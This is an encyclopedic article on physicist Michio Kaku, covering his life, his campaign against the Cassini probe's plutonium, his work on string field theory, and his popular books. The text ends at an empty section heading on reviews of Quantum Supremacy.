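# Michio Kaku: physicist, science popularizer and commentator on AI

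## Kaku's life and career

Michio Kaku (born 24 January 1947 in San Jose, California) is an American theoretical physicist at the City College of New York, part of the City University of New York (CUNY). In 1974, Kaku and Keiji Kikkawa of Osaka University wrote the first papers on string field theory, a branch of string theory. The public knows him mainly from his popular books, radio and television. He has also campaigned against nuclear weapons and against plutonium in spacecraft, and he often comments on artificial intelligence.

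### Childhood and the garage accelerator

Kaku's parents met in the Tule Lake camp in northern California, where the US government confined Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Kaku told PBS's *the wire* that his parents lost their property, lived behind barbed wire from 1942 to 1946 and were "dirt poor" when he was born. His father then worked as a gardener and his mother as a maid, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kaku, Michio 1947-*. The entry calls them kibei, which it defines as Japanese immigrants who went back to Japan for their schooling. The word normally means people born in America and schooled in Japan, which fits Kaku's statement that both parents were born in California.

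Kaku traces his interest in physics to 1955, when he was eight and Albert Einstein died. A newspaper photograph showed unfinished work on Einstein's desk, and Kaku wanted to know what it was. Einstein had been working on a unified field theory, an attempt to describe gravity and electromagnetism with one set of equations. Kaku is the only source for this story.

The accelerator story has somewhat better support. *Michio Kaku*, a page from Society for Science, which runs the national science fair, confirms that Kaku competed in 1963 with a particle accelerator built in his parents' garage. The details come from Kaku. He told PBS that the machine was a 2.3-million-electron-volt betatron, which uses a changing magnetic field to speed electrons around a ring. He got 400 pounds of transformer steel and 22 miles of copper wire from Westinghouse, and the family wound the wire on a high school football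 field. His mother ran with it to the 50-yard line, and his father took it from there to the far goalpost.

Accounts of the accelerator largely agree on the length of its wire. Kaku gave it as 22 miles to Asian Week in 1994 and again in Big Think's *An Atom Smasher in the Garage*, and the American Physical Society's *Michio Kaku* gives the same figure. This agreement is weak confirmation, since all the accounts seem to originate with Kaku. Other details vary. The American Physical Society lists scrap metal instead of transformer steel and gives the energy as 2.3 electron-volts, which is a million times too low and surely a misprint. Some retellings say the accelerator produced antimatter, but Kaku told Big Think that he had photographed antimatter tracks in a separate and apparently earlier project.

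It is also unclear how well the machine worked. The magnetic field Kaku claims, 20,000 times the Earth's, is about one tesla, which is plausible for an iron-core electromagnet. But PBS mentions blown fuses and no measured beam, so 2.3 million electron-volts was probably the energy Kaku designed the machine to reach.

Edward Teller, who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb and was a leading figure behind the American hydrogen bomb, noticed Kaku's project at the fair in Albuquerque, New Mexico, as Physics Today's *Michio Kaku* (2017) also records. Teller took Kaku on as a protégé and helped him get a Hertz Engineering Scholarship, which paid for Harvard.

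### Harvard, the army and Berkeley

Kaku graduated from Harvard in 1968 with highest honors in physics. He came first in his physics class, according to the biography printed with *Speech at Cape Canaveral* (Kaku, 1997). About to be drafted, he joined the US Army that year. He did basic training at Fort Benning in Georgia and advanced infantry training at Fort Lewis in Washington State, and left in 1970 without being sent to Vietnam.

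Kaku was a research assistant at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1970 to 1972, according to his City College of New York faculty profile. He earned his doctorate there in 1972 under Stanley Mandelstam, with the thesis *Spin and Unitarity in Dual Resonance Models*. Dual resonance models were formulas for what happens when strongly interacting particles, such as protons, collide. Around 1970 several physicists realized that the formulas describe tiny vibrating strings, so Kaku entered string theory almost at its start.

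### String theory and the theory of everything

In ordinary particle physics, an electron is a point with no size. String theory is the proposal that every elementary particle is a vibration of a tiny one-dimensional string. There is only one basic kind of string, and the way it vibrates determines the particle's mass and other properties. Different vibrations therefore appear to us as different particles, much as one violin string can sound many notes.

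The theory is attractive mainly because it includes gravity. Physicists know of four forces: gravity, electromagnetism, the strong nuclear force that holds atomic nuclei together, and the weak nuclear force behind some kinds of radioactive decay. Quantum theory describes the last three very well. Einstein's general relativity describes gravity separately, and when physicists treat gravity as an exchange of point particles, the calculations produce infinite answers that the usual methods cannot remove. A theory of everything would be a single theory of all four forces.

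String theory is a candidate for two reasons. Strings meet over a small region of space rather than at a single point, which controls the infinities. One of the string's vibrations also has exactly the properties that physicists expect of the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity, so the theory produces gravity without assuming it. However, the mathematics is consistent only with extra dimensions. The standard versions have ten (nine of space and one of time), and theorists suppose that six of the space dimensions are curled up too small to notice. No experiment has confirmed the theory, and probing strings directly would probably take energies far beyond those of any existing accelerator.

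According to City College, Kaku's research aims to unify the four fundamental forces. He told the International Examiner in 2000 that the equation unifying them would let people "read the mind of God".

### Academic posts

After a postdoctoral year as a lecturer at Princeton University (1972–73), Kaku joined City College as an assistant professor in 1973. He gained tenure in 1976 and became an associate professor in 1978 and a full professor in 1984. These dates are from City College, a better authority on its own ranks than the encyclopedia entry, which lists him as an associate professor from the beginning and a full professor from 1983.

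Kaku later took the Henry Semat chair in theoretical physics and also holds a post at the CUNY Graduate Center. He spent time at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1973 and 1990, and at New York University. His courses at City College have ranged from mathematical methods to Physics of Science Fiction.

### Nuclear weapons

Teller's patronage could have led to a career in weapons design, but Kaku says he turned it down. He credits programs on Pacifica Radio, a noncommercial network he listened to as a student in California, with turning him against nuclear war. The account is his own, but his later activity is consistent with it. In 1982 Kaku and Jennifer Trainer edited *Nuclear Power: Both Sides*, a collection of arguments for and against the technology. In 1987 he and Daniel Axelrod published *To Win a Nuclear War: The Pentagon's Secret War Plans*. Kaku also sat on the national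 board of the disarmament group SANE/Freeze, later Peace Action. He was still lecturing on the subject in April 1995, the date Alternative Radio's *Michio Kaku* gives for a recording called "The Legacy of Nuclear Weapons".

### The Cassini dispute

Kaku's best-known campaign concerned Cassini, a $3.4 billion probe that NASA and its European and Italian partners were preparing to send to Saturn. Sunlight at Saturn is about 1% as strong as at Earth, so Cassini drew its electricity from three radioisotope thermoelectric generators, which turn the heat of decaying plutonium into current. The generators held 72 pounds of plutonium dioxide, according to *Power Sources for Deep Space Probes* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. Physics Today's *Countdown for Cassini Mission to Saturn Begins* (1997) gives about 50 pounds, roughly the weight of the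 isotope plutonium-238 alone. This isotope is most dangerous as fine dust, because particles that lodge in the lungs can cause cancer.

An accident could release it at two main points. The rocket might fail during launch, or the probe might hit the atmosphere in August 1999, when it was due to swing past Earth to gain speed from the planet's gravity.

Kaku told Physics Today that he had never questioned NASA's methods until he read Richard Feynman's article on the 1986 Challenger explosion. By 1997 he was speaking at protests outside Cape Canaveral. Other critics included Alan Kohn, who had worked on NASA's emergency plans for earlier plutonium missions, and the medical physicist John Gofman, whom The Christian Science Monitor's *The Risk of Cassini Probe Plutonium* names alongside Kaku.

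Kaku's technical case, *A Scientific Critique of the Accident Risks from the Cassini Space Mission*, went online in August 1997. It examined NASA's 1995 environmental impact statement, which put the worst case at 2,300 cancer deaths over 50 years. That number depends on how much plutonium escapes, how much land it contaminates and how many people live there, and Kaku argued that NASA had underestimated all three.

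- **Escape.** For a launch accident NASA assumed a release of at most 28.7 curies out of about 400,000, or less than 0.01%. Kaku replied that NASA had tested the generators against heat, shrapnel and blast pressure separately but never all at once, and suggested that 30% to 40% was more realistic.
- **Area.** NASA first assumed that a flyby accident would contaminate about 2,000 square kilometers, then cut this to 7.9. Kaku saw no justification for so large a cut and accused NASA of ignoring the wind.
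- **People.** NASA used average population densities. A true worst case, Kaku wrote, would put the plutonium over a city such as New York or Tokyo.

Kaku concluded that the death toll from a Cassini accident could be 100 times higher, over 200,000, and he presented that figure to general readers in *200,000 could be killed in Cassini accident*.

Some of this was fair. A figure like 28.7 curies implies a precision that no one had, and Kaku was right to ask for error bars. He also had a point that averaging over where the debris might land tells you about the expected harm and not about the worst case. But the 30% to 40% was a guess too, with no full test behind it, and the critique contains no worked calculation that arrives at the factor of 100. One step is simply wrong. Kaku reasoned from the red color of a fireball to temperatures of about 4,000 °C, but things that glow red are far cooler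 than that, and a body at 4,000 °C looks nearly white. (His argument for local hot spots did not rest on this alone.)

NASA had meanwhile lowered its estimate of the flyby's worst-case toll from 2,300 to 120, in a supplementary impact statement (1997) that drew on newer safety analyses. Beverly Cook, who oversaw the generators' safety analysis at the Department of Energy, told Physics Today that the first figure was preliminary and that engineers had since changed the flyby path to reduce the risk. Kaku was unpersuaded. "They're making these numbers up," he told Mother Jones in *Cassini Controversy* (1997), which introduced him as a professor of nuclear physics, although his field was string theory.

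The larger disagreement was over how likely an accident was. GAO reports NASA's odds of a plutonium release as 1 in 1,490 early in the launch and 1 in 476 later in it, with less than one extra cancer death expected in either case. NASA put the chance of the probe hitting the atmosphere during the flyby at less than one in a million. It expected the heat of re-entry at that speed to damage the generators and release some plutonium despite the protective casings, so its safety case for the flyby depended on navigation. The planned path would miss Earth by a wide margin unless something altered the probe's course, and controllers would steer it closer in small steps over the last 50 days. NASA convened a panel of independent experts, which found the flyby odds reasonable. A separate interagency review, with about 50 technical experts, independently analyzed the mission's nuclear safety and reported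 no significant differences from NASA's analysis.

Kaku answered that such calculations leave out human error. Most of the one-in-a-million figure, he wrote, came from the chance of a micrometeorite strike, whereas real disasters such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the misshapen mirror of the Hubble telescope came from bad design and people's mistakes. "You cannot simulate stupidity," he told Physics Today. This seems to be the strongest part of the critique, because a model can include only the failures its builders think of. However, this argument does not provide another estimate of the risk. Kaku pointed out that the Titan IV rocket failed about once in 20 launches, but a failed launch need not break open the generators, so that rate cannot replace NASA's estimate.

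Kaku wanted a smaller probe running on solar cells and fuel cells. He read NASA's figures as showing that a solar Cassini would be only 130 pounds too heavy to launch, and he thought NASA could fix this by leaving out a few experiments. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had studied solar power and rejected it because the panels would be too large and heavy, would make the craft hard to maneuver and might not last the 12-year mission. Kaku wanted to replace about 800 watts, and according to GAO, solar cells at the time were 18% to 19% efficient. Producing that much power in sunlight 1% as strong as Earth's would take more than 300 square meters of cells, an area larger than a tennis court. A much smaller probe would have needed fewer cells but would have changed the mission.

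Cassini launched on 15 October 1997. Opponents then tried to stop its flyby of Earth, as the study *Public, Expert, and Activist Perceptions* describes, but the probe passed safely on 18 August 1999. It reached Saturn in 2004 and operated there until 2017. The safe flyby is weak evidence about who had estimated the risk correctly, since one success is about as likely if the true risk is one in a thousand as if it is one in a million. In his critique, Kaku had called an accident unlikely and allowed that the mission might go perfectly.

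## String field theory and Kaku's part in it

In the early 1970s physicists could describe the motion of a single string and calculate how strings scatter off each other, but they had no field theory of strings, a set of equations that by itself produces all the joining and splitting. Kaku and Kikkawa published one in 1974. Siegel explains in his 1988 textbook, *Introduction to String Field Theory*, that physicists first used strings to describe hadrons, the family of strongly interacting particles that includes the proton. String theory was not yet a candidate theory of everything when Kaku and Kikkawa published their work.

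### The missing field theory

A moving particle traces a line in spacetime, and a moving string traces a surface. When two strings join, the surface looks like a pair of trousers, with two legs merging at the waist. The original method assigns a number to each surface and adds the numbers for all the surfaces that connect the incoming strings to the outgoing ones. This works well for collisions, but the physicist has to decide at the start how many strings come in and go out, so the method cannot handle effects that involve an indefinite number of strings, such as a change in the state of empty space.

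Stettinger (2025), in *Selected topics in string field theory*, explains the gap by comparing string theory with gravity. Someone who knew every rule for collisions between gravitons would still find it very hard to calculate the shape of spacetime around a black hole. General relativity has an action, a single formula from which physicists can derive both the collision rules and that shape. String theory had rules for collisions between strings but no such formula.

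It was not obvious that a field theory of strings could exist, because of a problem with double counting. Two ordinary particles can scatter by merging into one particle that then splits, or by passing a particle between them, and a field theory adds the two contributions. In the dual resonance models that Kaku studied for his doctorate, the first contribution, summed over all possible intermediate particles, already equals the second, so adding them would count the same process twice.

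### Second quantization

Ordinary quantum mechanics describes a single particle with a wave function, which gives the chance of finding the particle at each point *x*. Second quantization turns the wave function into a field operator Φ(*x*), which can create or destroy a particle at *x*, so the number of particles is no longer fixed at one.

Spradlin and Volovich, in *Light-Cone String Field Theory in a Plane Wave*, a set of lectures from 2003, build up the theory in this way, starting with a particle. They sum up the resulting energy formula as

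*H* = *a*†*a* + *g*(*a*†*aa* + *a*†*a*†*a*)

Here *a* destroys a particle, *a*† creates one, and *g* sets the strength of the interaction. The first term counts the particles and adds up their energies. The term *a*†*aa* destroys two particles and creates one, so two particles join. The term *a*†*a*†*a* destroys one and creates two, so one particle splits. If *g* is zero, the number of particles never changes.

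For strings the formula looks the same, but *a* and *a*† destroy and create whole strings. A few numbers give a particle's position, but describing a string's position requires the position of every point along it, written *x*(σ). The string field Φ[*x*(σ)] is therefore a function of the string's entire shape. Physicists can break a shape down into its average position and a list of vibrations, so one string field amounts to infinitely many particle fields, one for each state of vibration. Kaku and Kikkawa presented this as a major departure from ordinary field theories, which start with a definite set of particles.

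The vertex, the term that describes how strings join and split, follows mostly from continuity. Two strings can join into a third only if, laid end to end, they have exactly its shape at that moment; otherwise the vertex is zero. Spradlin and Volovich point out that continuity does not determine how the strength of the interaction depends on the strings' momenta.

### The light-cone gauge

There are many ways to put coordinates on the surface that a string traces out, and the physics cannot depend on the choice. The light-cone gauge fixes one choice by measuring time with *x*⁺ = (*t* + *z*)/√2, a mixture of ordinary time *t* and one direction of space *z*, in units where the speed of light is 1. Goddard and colleagues used this kind of coordinate in *Massless relativistic string* to work out the quantum theory of a single free string. The simplest string theory, the bosonic string, needs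 26 dimensions. In the light-cone gauge only 24 of them carry independent vibrations, and the motion in the other two follows from these.

The gauge also gives each string a length proportional to one component of its momentum. This length is used for bookkeeping and is not the string's physical length. Collisions conserve total momentum and therefore total length, so strings of length 2 and 3 join into a string of length 5.

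Stanley Mandelstam, Kaku's doctoral adviser, turned this into a picture of interacting strings in 1973. In his diagrams, a string becomes a flat strip as wide as the string is long. Two strips run side by side with a cut between them, and the strings join where the cut ends. The diagrams showed which surfaces to include and how to calculate with them, but they were rules for individual collisions, not yet a field theory.

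### The two papers of 1974

Kikkawa, who later worked at Osaka University, was then Kaku's colleague at City College. Their first paper, "Field Theory of Relativistic Strings. I. Trees", reached *Physical Review D* on 14 March 1974. In outline, the action for open strings (strings with two free ends) is

*S* = free term + *g* × three-string term + *g*² × four-string term

The free term describes strings that travel without touching. The three-string term describes two strings joining at their ends or one string breaking in two. In the four-string term, two strings touch at points along their length, break there and swap pieces. For example, strings of lengths 5 and 2 can become strings of lengths 3 and 4.

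Kaku and Kikkawa first quantized the free string and found its Green's function, which describes how likely a string with one shape is to have another shape later. They then added the three-string interaction and dealt with the double counting. In the light-cone gauge, the description includes the time at which strings join or split, so a surface on which strings join and then split differs from one on which they split and then join. Each surface therefore appears only once when physicists add up all the diagrams. Kaku and Kikkawa completed this argument for tree diagrams, which have no closed loops, with any number of strings.

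The four-string interaction came last. Bernardes and Portugal (2024), in *A two parameter family of lightcone-like hyperbolic string vertices*, explain that open strings need it because, for some arrangements of incoming and outgoing strings, joining and splitting alone miss part of the range of surfaces, which the four-string term supplies. Kaku and Kikkawa also found that this term gives the theory a Yang–Mills structure in the limit where strings shrink to points, so that limit is a sensible particle theory. Yang–Mills theories, which include those of the strong and weak nuclear forces, contain terms in which four force-carrying particles meet.

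The second paper, "II. Loops and Pomerons", extended the method to loops, in which a string splits and the pieces rejoin, and to closed strings, which form rings. Physicists then called closed strings Pomerons, a name from the study of hadrons. The graviton is a vibration of a closed string, so this part of the work mattered more once string theory became a theory of gravity.

Kikkawa compared the work to Freeman Dyson's formalism for ordinary field theory in a lecture, *Field Theory of Relativistic Strings*. The comparison is apt because both derive the rules for diagrams from an underlying field.

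### Is Kaku a co-founder of string field theory?

Biographies often call Kaku a co-founder of string field theory. The description is justified, since Kaku and Kikkawa's papers were among the first on the subject and specialists still name the light-cone theory after them. Erler and Matsunaga (2020), in *Mapping between Witten and Lightcone String Field Theories*, write of "the traditional lightcone string field theory of Kaku and Kikkawa", but add that it rests on Mandelstam's picture. Kaku and Kikkawa supplied the field and the action that generate the interactions, whose geometry Mandelstam had already worked out.

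Eugène Cremmer and Jean-Loup Gervais did similar work at the same time. They published on the joining and splitting of strings in 1974, and published "Infinite Component Field Theory of Interacting Relativistic Strings and Dual Theory" in 1975. The 1975 title describes the same idea, a string field as a field with infinitely many components. *Sigma model approach to string theory* (2026) cites the 1975 paper alongside Kaku and Kikkawa's.

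"Co-founder" is therefore a fair description of Kaku if it means one of about five people, but it would be misleading if it suggested that he and Kikkawa did everything or that the field still mostly uses their version. Stettinger's short history of the subject begins with a "first seminal paper" by Edward Witten in 1986.

### What the light-cone gauge hides, and Witten's theory

The light-cone gauge keeps only the physical vibrations of the string. Ando, Fujii and colleagues note in *A consistent light-cone-gauge superstring field theory* (2024) that this makes it easy to see that probabilities add up to one. The drawback is that the gauge singles out one direction of space. A string's length depends on its momentum, which depends on who is measuring it, so observers moving at different speeds disagree about the lengths and the geometry of a collision. Their predictions still agree, as relativity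 requires, but this is not apparent from the equations.

A covariant theory is one whose equations have the same form for all observers. Marshall and Ramond made an early attempt at one for strings, but it left out quantum effects that spoil the symmetry they relied on. Witten's theory of 1986 was much more successful. In it every string has the same length, whatever its momentum. When two strings join, the right half of one sticks to the left half of the other, and the two remaining halves form the new string. The action has a free term and a single three-string term. *A cubic closed string field theory* (Erbin, 2026) explains that this one interaction covers the whole range of surfaces, so Witten's theory needs no four-string term.

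Witten's theory also includes unphysical vibrations, but a large symmetry of its equations keeps them from affecting the results. The theory has proved much more useful than Kaku and Kikkawa's, though these extra vibrations make it look less simple. According to Erbin, most explicit calculations in string field theory in recent decades have relied on it. One example is the exact solution for the "tachyon vacuum" that Martin Schnabl found in 2005. The ordinary state of open bosonic strings is unstable, as the presence of a tachyon shows, and the tachyon vacuum is the stable state it decays into.

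### The Kaku vertex

In 1988 Kaku proposed a string field theory that lies between the light-cone theory and Witten's. It adds a fixed length *l* to every string, half at each end. The original part of the string joins and splits by the light-cone rule, while the added pieces stick together as in Witten's theory.

When *l* = 1, the strings of length 2 and 3 that join into one of length 5 instead have lengths 3 and 4 and join into one of length 6. The new string is one unit shorter than the other two combined because the last half unit of the first lies against the first half unit of the second, and these two stretches stick together and drop out. The table shows what happens as *l* grows.

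| Added length *l* | First string | Second string | Joined string | Share of first string that sticks | Share of second string that sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| 100 | 102 | 103 | 105 | 49.0% | 48.5% |

When the added length *l* is zero, this is the light-cone rule. As *l* grows without limit, the original differences in length stop mattering, and half of each string sticks to half of the other, which is Witten's rule. Erler and Matsunaga confirm this with formulas in which the width of each strip equals its momentum plus *l*. They recover Witten's theory after rescaling the very wide strips. They also show that the four-string term covers a smaller and smaller range of surfaces as *l* grows, and finally vanishes.

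### Recent use of Kaku's idea

Physicists have found a new use for the 1988 proposal since 2020. They had long expected the light-cone theory and Witten's theory to be equivalent, but did not know how to translate the field of one into the field of the other. Erler and Matsunaga connected the two theories using what they named "Kaku vertices". They began with a theory that combines light-cone interactions with the extra vibrations of a covariant theory, and showed that removing those vibrations gives exactly Kaku and Kikkawa's theory. They then increased *l* in tiny steps. Each step slightly redefines the string field, and together the steps lead to Witten's theory.

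The translation is not yet complete. If one string has far less momentum than the others, its interactions with highly excited strings can grow exponentially, and the sums are no longer finite. Erler and Matsunaga call this the soft string problem and leave it for later work.

Ando (2023), in *The classical solutions with k₋ = 0 in Kaku theory*, used the same vertices to carry solutions of Witten's theory over to Kaku's. The tachyon vacuum is the same everywhere in space, so the strings that make it up have no momentum. In the light-cone theory they would have zero length, and the joining rule would break down. In Kaku's theory they all have length *l*, so they join exactly as in Witten's theory, and the solutions keep the same energy. Ando has not shown that a solution always has the same physical meaning in both theories. *Closed string amplitudes around tachyon vacuum solution in Kaku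 theory* (2023) examines how closed strings behave around the tachyon vacuum, which is unclear in Witten's theory. The hope is that Kaku's theory will make this clear.

Two papers from 2024 extended the idea. Ando, Fujii and colleagues applied it to superstring theories, the versions of string theory that include matter particles. A direct extension gave infinite results when two interaction points met. They proposed to avoid this by attaching short extra strips, called stubs, to the strings at each vertex, and they checked that the result is finite in one four-string case.

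Bernardes and Portugal extended Kaku's vertices to closed strings. The light-cone theory of closed strings needs only a three-string interaction term but is not covariant, whereas the standard covariant theories need infinitely many interaction terms. The new family of vertices connects these two kinds of theory through one number, which sets how strongly a string's length depends on its momentum, from no dependence to full proportionality.

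Erler (2024), in *Open string field theory in lightcone gauge*, took a more general approach that does not depend on Kaku's vertices. Erler started from any covariant theory of open bosonic strings, imposed the light-cone gauge where possible, and found that the interactions always become Mandelstam's diagrams with stubs attached. Kaku and Kikkawa's theory is the case without stubs.

No papers from 2025 or 2026 seem to use Kaku vertices. Erbin's paper of November 2026 simplifies the covariant theory of closed strings in a different way, by adding an infinite series of helper fields so that the action needs only three-string terms. Kaku's 1988 idea is still useful to specialists, but mainly as a way to connect two other theories. The recent papers come largely from groups in Prague and Japan. Stettinger considers string field theory a small area compared with other parts of string theory.

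### Supergravity and textbooks

Kaku also worked on supergravity, which combines gravity with supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between matter particles and force carriers. In 1977 and 1978 he, Paul Townsend and Peter van Nieuwenhuizen developed conformal supergravity, a version whose equations do not change when lengths are rescaled by different amounts in different places. Kaku later wrote graduate textbooks, including *Introduction to Superstrings* (1988) and *Quantum Field Theory: A Modern Introduction* (1993).

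### The standing of string theory

None of this work shows that strings exist. As it stands, Kaku and Kikkawa's original theory cannot describe the real world, because it has 26 dimensions and an unstable vacuum and leaves out matter particles such as electrons. Superstring theory avoids some of these problems but needs extra dimensions and supersymmetry, which in its usual form predicts a partner for every known particle. Experimenters have searched extensively for these partners and, as Stettinger acknowledges, have found none. Nobody has observed extra dimensions either. These results do not refute string theory, because the partners may be too heavy and the dimensions too small to detect, but that possibility also makes the theory hard to test.

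Defenders reply by pointing to gravity. Besides containing the graviton, string theory is consistent only if the spacetime in which the strings move obeys Einstein's equations, at least to a first approximation. This is impressive for a theory that began as a description of hadrons and a good reason to take string theory seriously. But physicists already knew Einstein's equations, so recovering them does not test the theory as a successful new prediction would.

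Siegel made a more modest case in 1988. He argued that even if strings do not describe nature, they are the only consistent toy models of quantum gravity, and physicists can still learn about it from them. The word "only" is disputable, since researchers also pursue other approaches, such as loop quantum gravity. The rest of the argument is reasonable and applies well to Kaku's own papers, because the relation between the light-cone theory and Witten's is a mathematical question whose answer does not depend on whether real particles are strings.

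## Books, broadcasting and the dispute over Quantum Supremacy

Kaku began writing popular physics with *Beyond Einstein* (1987), an introduction to superstrings, his own research field. He wrote it with Jennifer Trainer, his co-editor on the nuclear power collection. His later books covered medicine, space travel, the brain and, in *Quantum Supremacy* (2023), quantum computers. Two scientists praised *Quantum Supremacy* in the journal *Science*, but a week later a leading quantum computing theorist told readers not to buy the book.

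### How the subject widened

*Hyperspace* (1994) was still close to Kaku's research. Its theme is that the four forces look simpler in a world with more dimensions. Theodor Kaluza gave the first striking example in 1921, when he wrote Einstein's equations of gravity for five dimensions instead of four and found the equations of electromagnetism among them. The New York Times put *Hyperspace* on its list of notable books for 1994, but Ian Crawford, who reviewed it for the astronomy journal *The Observatory* in 1996, complained of sweeping generalizations and poor referencing, and found even the account of superstrings weak.

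In *Visions* (1997) Kaku moved on to computers and biotechnology, and in *Parallel Worlds* (2004) he returned to cosmology. Kirkus Reviews (2010) remarked that he "sometimes stumbles when he strays beyond physics", but one of its examples is a physics error. Kaku, a string theorist, had written that plucking a musical string harder produces a different note, when it mainly makes the same note louder.

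The books that followed were mostly about the future. *Physics of the Impossible* came out in 2008 and *Physics of the Future* in 2011. Kaku then wrote about the brain in *The Future of the Mind* (2014) and about Mars and interstellar travel in *The Future of Humanity* (2018). All four were New York Times bestsellers, and Kaku's publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises *The Future of the Mind* as a number one bestseller.

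*The God Equation* (2021) returned to string theory and entered the New York Times bestseller list at number six. "The power of string theory is that it unifies the forces of nature," Kaku said in PBS's *Michio Kaku on his lifelong search for the God equation*. In his review of the same name, *The God Equation*, the science writer Brian Clegg (2021) found the book readable but was not convinced that string theory is valid or could lead to as much innovation as Newton's physics or quantum theory did. Clegg's doubt is reasonable, since engineers could build on those earlier theories only because experiments had confirmed them.

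*Quantum Supremacy* was also a New York Times bestseller, according to the publisher's page Penguin Random House's *Quantum Supremacy*.

### Three classes of impossibility

*Physics of the Impossible* shows Kaku's method most clearly. For each device from science fiction, he explains the physics it would need and puts it into one of three classes of impossibility.

| Class | Relation to known physics | Kaku's time scale | Examples |
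|---|---|---|---|
| I | Impossible today, but breaks no known law | Perhaps a century or two | Force fields, invisibility, teleportation |
| II | At the edge of what physicists understand | Thousands to millions of years | Time travel |
| III | Breaks the known laws | Only if physicists have the laws wrong | Perpetual motion, seeing the future |

Kaku puts invisibility, for example, in Class I because the obstacle is engineering. Light slows down when it enters water or glass, and the change of speed bends it. A material that bent light all the way around an object, the way a stream flows around a boulder and rejoins behind it, would hide the object. No natural material does this, but engineers can build metamaterials, whose tiny structures bend waves in unusual ways. In 2006 researchers from Duke University and Imperial College London steered microwaves around an object. Steering visible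 light would require much finer structures because its wavelength is tens of thousands of times shorter.

This works well as teaching, because the reader learns some optics and how to tell a hard engineering problem from a violation of physical law. It works less well as forecasting, because a technology can break no known law and still never become practical. Teleportation is also in Class I, because experiments have transferred the quantum state of one atom to another. But those experiments move information, not matter, and a human body contains nearly 10²⁸ atoms.

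Kaku turned to forecasting proper in *Physics of the Future*, for which he interviewed more than 300 scientists and other thinkers about life in 2100. Reviewing the book for Physics Today, Neil Gershenfeld (2011) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complained that Kaku passed on his interviewees' enthusiasm without checking the physics. For example, Kaku has a driver in 2100 say that a magnetically levitated car rarely needs fuel because there is almost no friction. Levitation removes friction with the road, but at high speed a car loses most of its energy to air resistance. Gershenfeld also objected that Kaku explained quantum computing through superposition alone and left out entanglement and measurement. Critics made much the same complaint about *Quantum Supremacy* twelve years later.

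### Radio and television

Kaku's radio program *Exploration* began at WBAI, the Pacifica station in New York, and other noncommercial stations carry it. KDRT's *Exploration with Michio Kaku* (2016), a program page from a community station in Davis, California, describes an hour on science, technology, politics and the environment, with topics from black holes to aging. KYRS's *Explorations* lists a weekly broadcast at six in the morning on another community station. *Science Fantastic*, his commercial radio program, started in April 2006 on 90 stations and later reached about 130.

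Kaku presented *Time*, a four-part BBC series about the nature of time, in February 2006 and the Discovery Channel's *2057* in January 2007. In 2008 he presented the BBC's *Visions of the Future*, a three-hour series on computers, medicine and quantum physics. On 1 December 2009 the Science Channel began airing his *Sci Fi Science: Physics of the Impossible*, 12 half-hour episodes based on his book *Physics of the Impossible*.

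In each episode of *Sci Fi Science*, Kaku designs a device on his laptop, then presents it to a group of science fiction fans. Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician and longtime critic of string theory, watched the first two episodes, on a warp drive and a portal to other universes. In a piece titled *Sci-Fi Science*, he reported finding almost no legitimate science in either, although the physicists Max Tegmark and Alan Guth took part in the second. Both designs relied on negative energy, which quantum theory allows in tiny amounts, but nobody knows how to collect enough for a warp drive. In the book, Kaku had put faster-than-light travel and parallel universes in Class II, perhaps millions of years away. Viewers could easily miss that warning because each episode ends with a finished design.

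### What Kaku claims for quantum computers

Kaku opens *Quantum Supremacy* with an experiment from 2019. Google's 53-qubit quantum computer, Sycamore, took 200 seconds to do a calculation that Google estimated would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. "Quantum supremacy" means that a quantum computer has done a task beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers, even if the task, like Sycamore's, isn't useful.

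About a third of the book covers the history of computing and quantum physics, and the rest is about what quantum computers might do. Kaku suggests that they could help explain the origin of life, improve fertilizers and batteries, make fusion power work, and cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease. One chapter is called "Immortality". At the end of the book, he proposes that quantum computers could solve the equations of string theory and pick out the solution that describes our universe.

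The chemistry is the most plausible part. Electrons in a molecule obey quantum mechanics, and the description an ordinary computer needs to represent them exactly roughly doubles in size with each qubit's worth of detail. Qubits obey the same laws, so a quantum computer could imitate the molecule directly. Bacteria, for instance, turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at everyday temperatures, while fertilizer factories need great heat and pressure. Chemists who could simulate the bacterial enzyme accurately might learn to copy it.

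### How a quantum computer gains speed

Most of the dispute over *Quantum Supremacy* is about what Kaku leaves out when he explains the speed of quantum computers. He uses the example of a mouse in a maze, and writes that an ordinary computer examines the paths one after another, while a quantum computer "analyzes all possible paths at the same time".

Ten qubits can be in a combination of all 1,024 strings of ten 0s and 1s, and *n* qubits in a combination of 2ⁿ strings. Each string has an amplitude, a number that can be positive or negative (or, more generally, complex). The square of its size is the chance that a measurement will return that string. A measurement returns only one string and destroys the combination. If a computer gives a trillion candidate answers equal amplitudes and then measures, its chance of getting the right one is one in a trillion, the same as guessing.

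The computer therefore has to change the amplitudes before it measures. Like waves, amplitudes can add up or cancel, which is called interference. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of steps that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers grow.

Lov Grover found such a method in 1996 for unstructured search, where nothing distinguishes the right candidate until the computer tests it, as with an unknown password. Each step has two parts. First the computer runs the test on the whole combination at once, in a way that reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude. Then it reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude below the average ends up the same distance above it. With four candidates, one step is enough:

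| Stage | Right answer's amplitude | Each wrong answer's amplitude | Chance of measuring the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 25% |
| After the sign change | −1/2 | 1/2 | 25% |
| After reflection about the average, 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Grover's algorithm takes about (π/4)√*N* steps to search *N* candidates. For a trillion candidates, that is about 785,000 steps, while an ordinary computer needs 500 billion tests on average, about 640,000 times as many. However, each quantum step is likely to be much slower than an ordinary one, and a machine that really tried everything at once would need only one step. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better than Grover's on this problem.

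Some problems have a structure that interference can exploit much further. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers by finding a repeating pattern in a related calculation. The best known classical methods are enormously slower for large numbers, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on factoring being hard. The gain from a quantum computer therefore depends heavily on the problem, which Kaku's maze does not show.

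### The reviews

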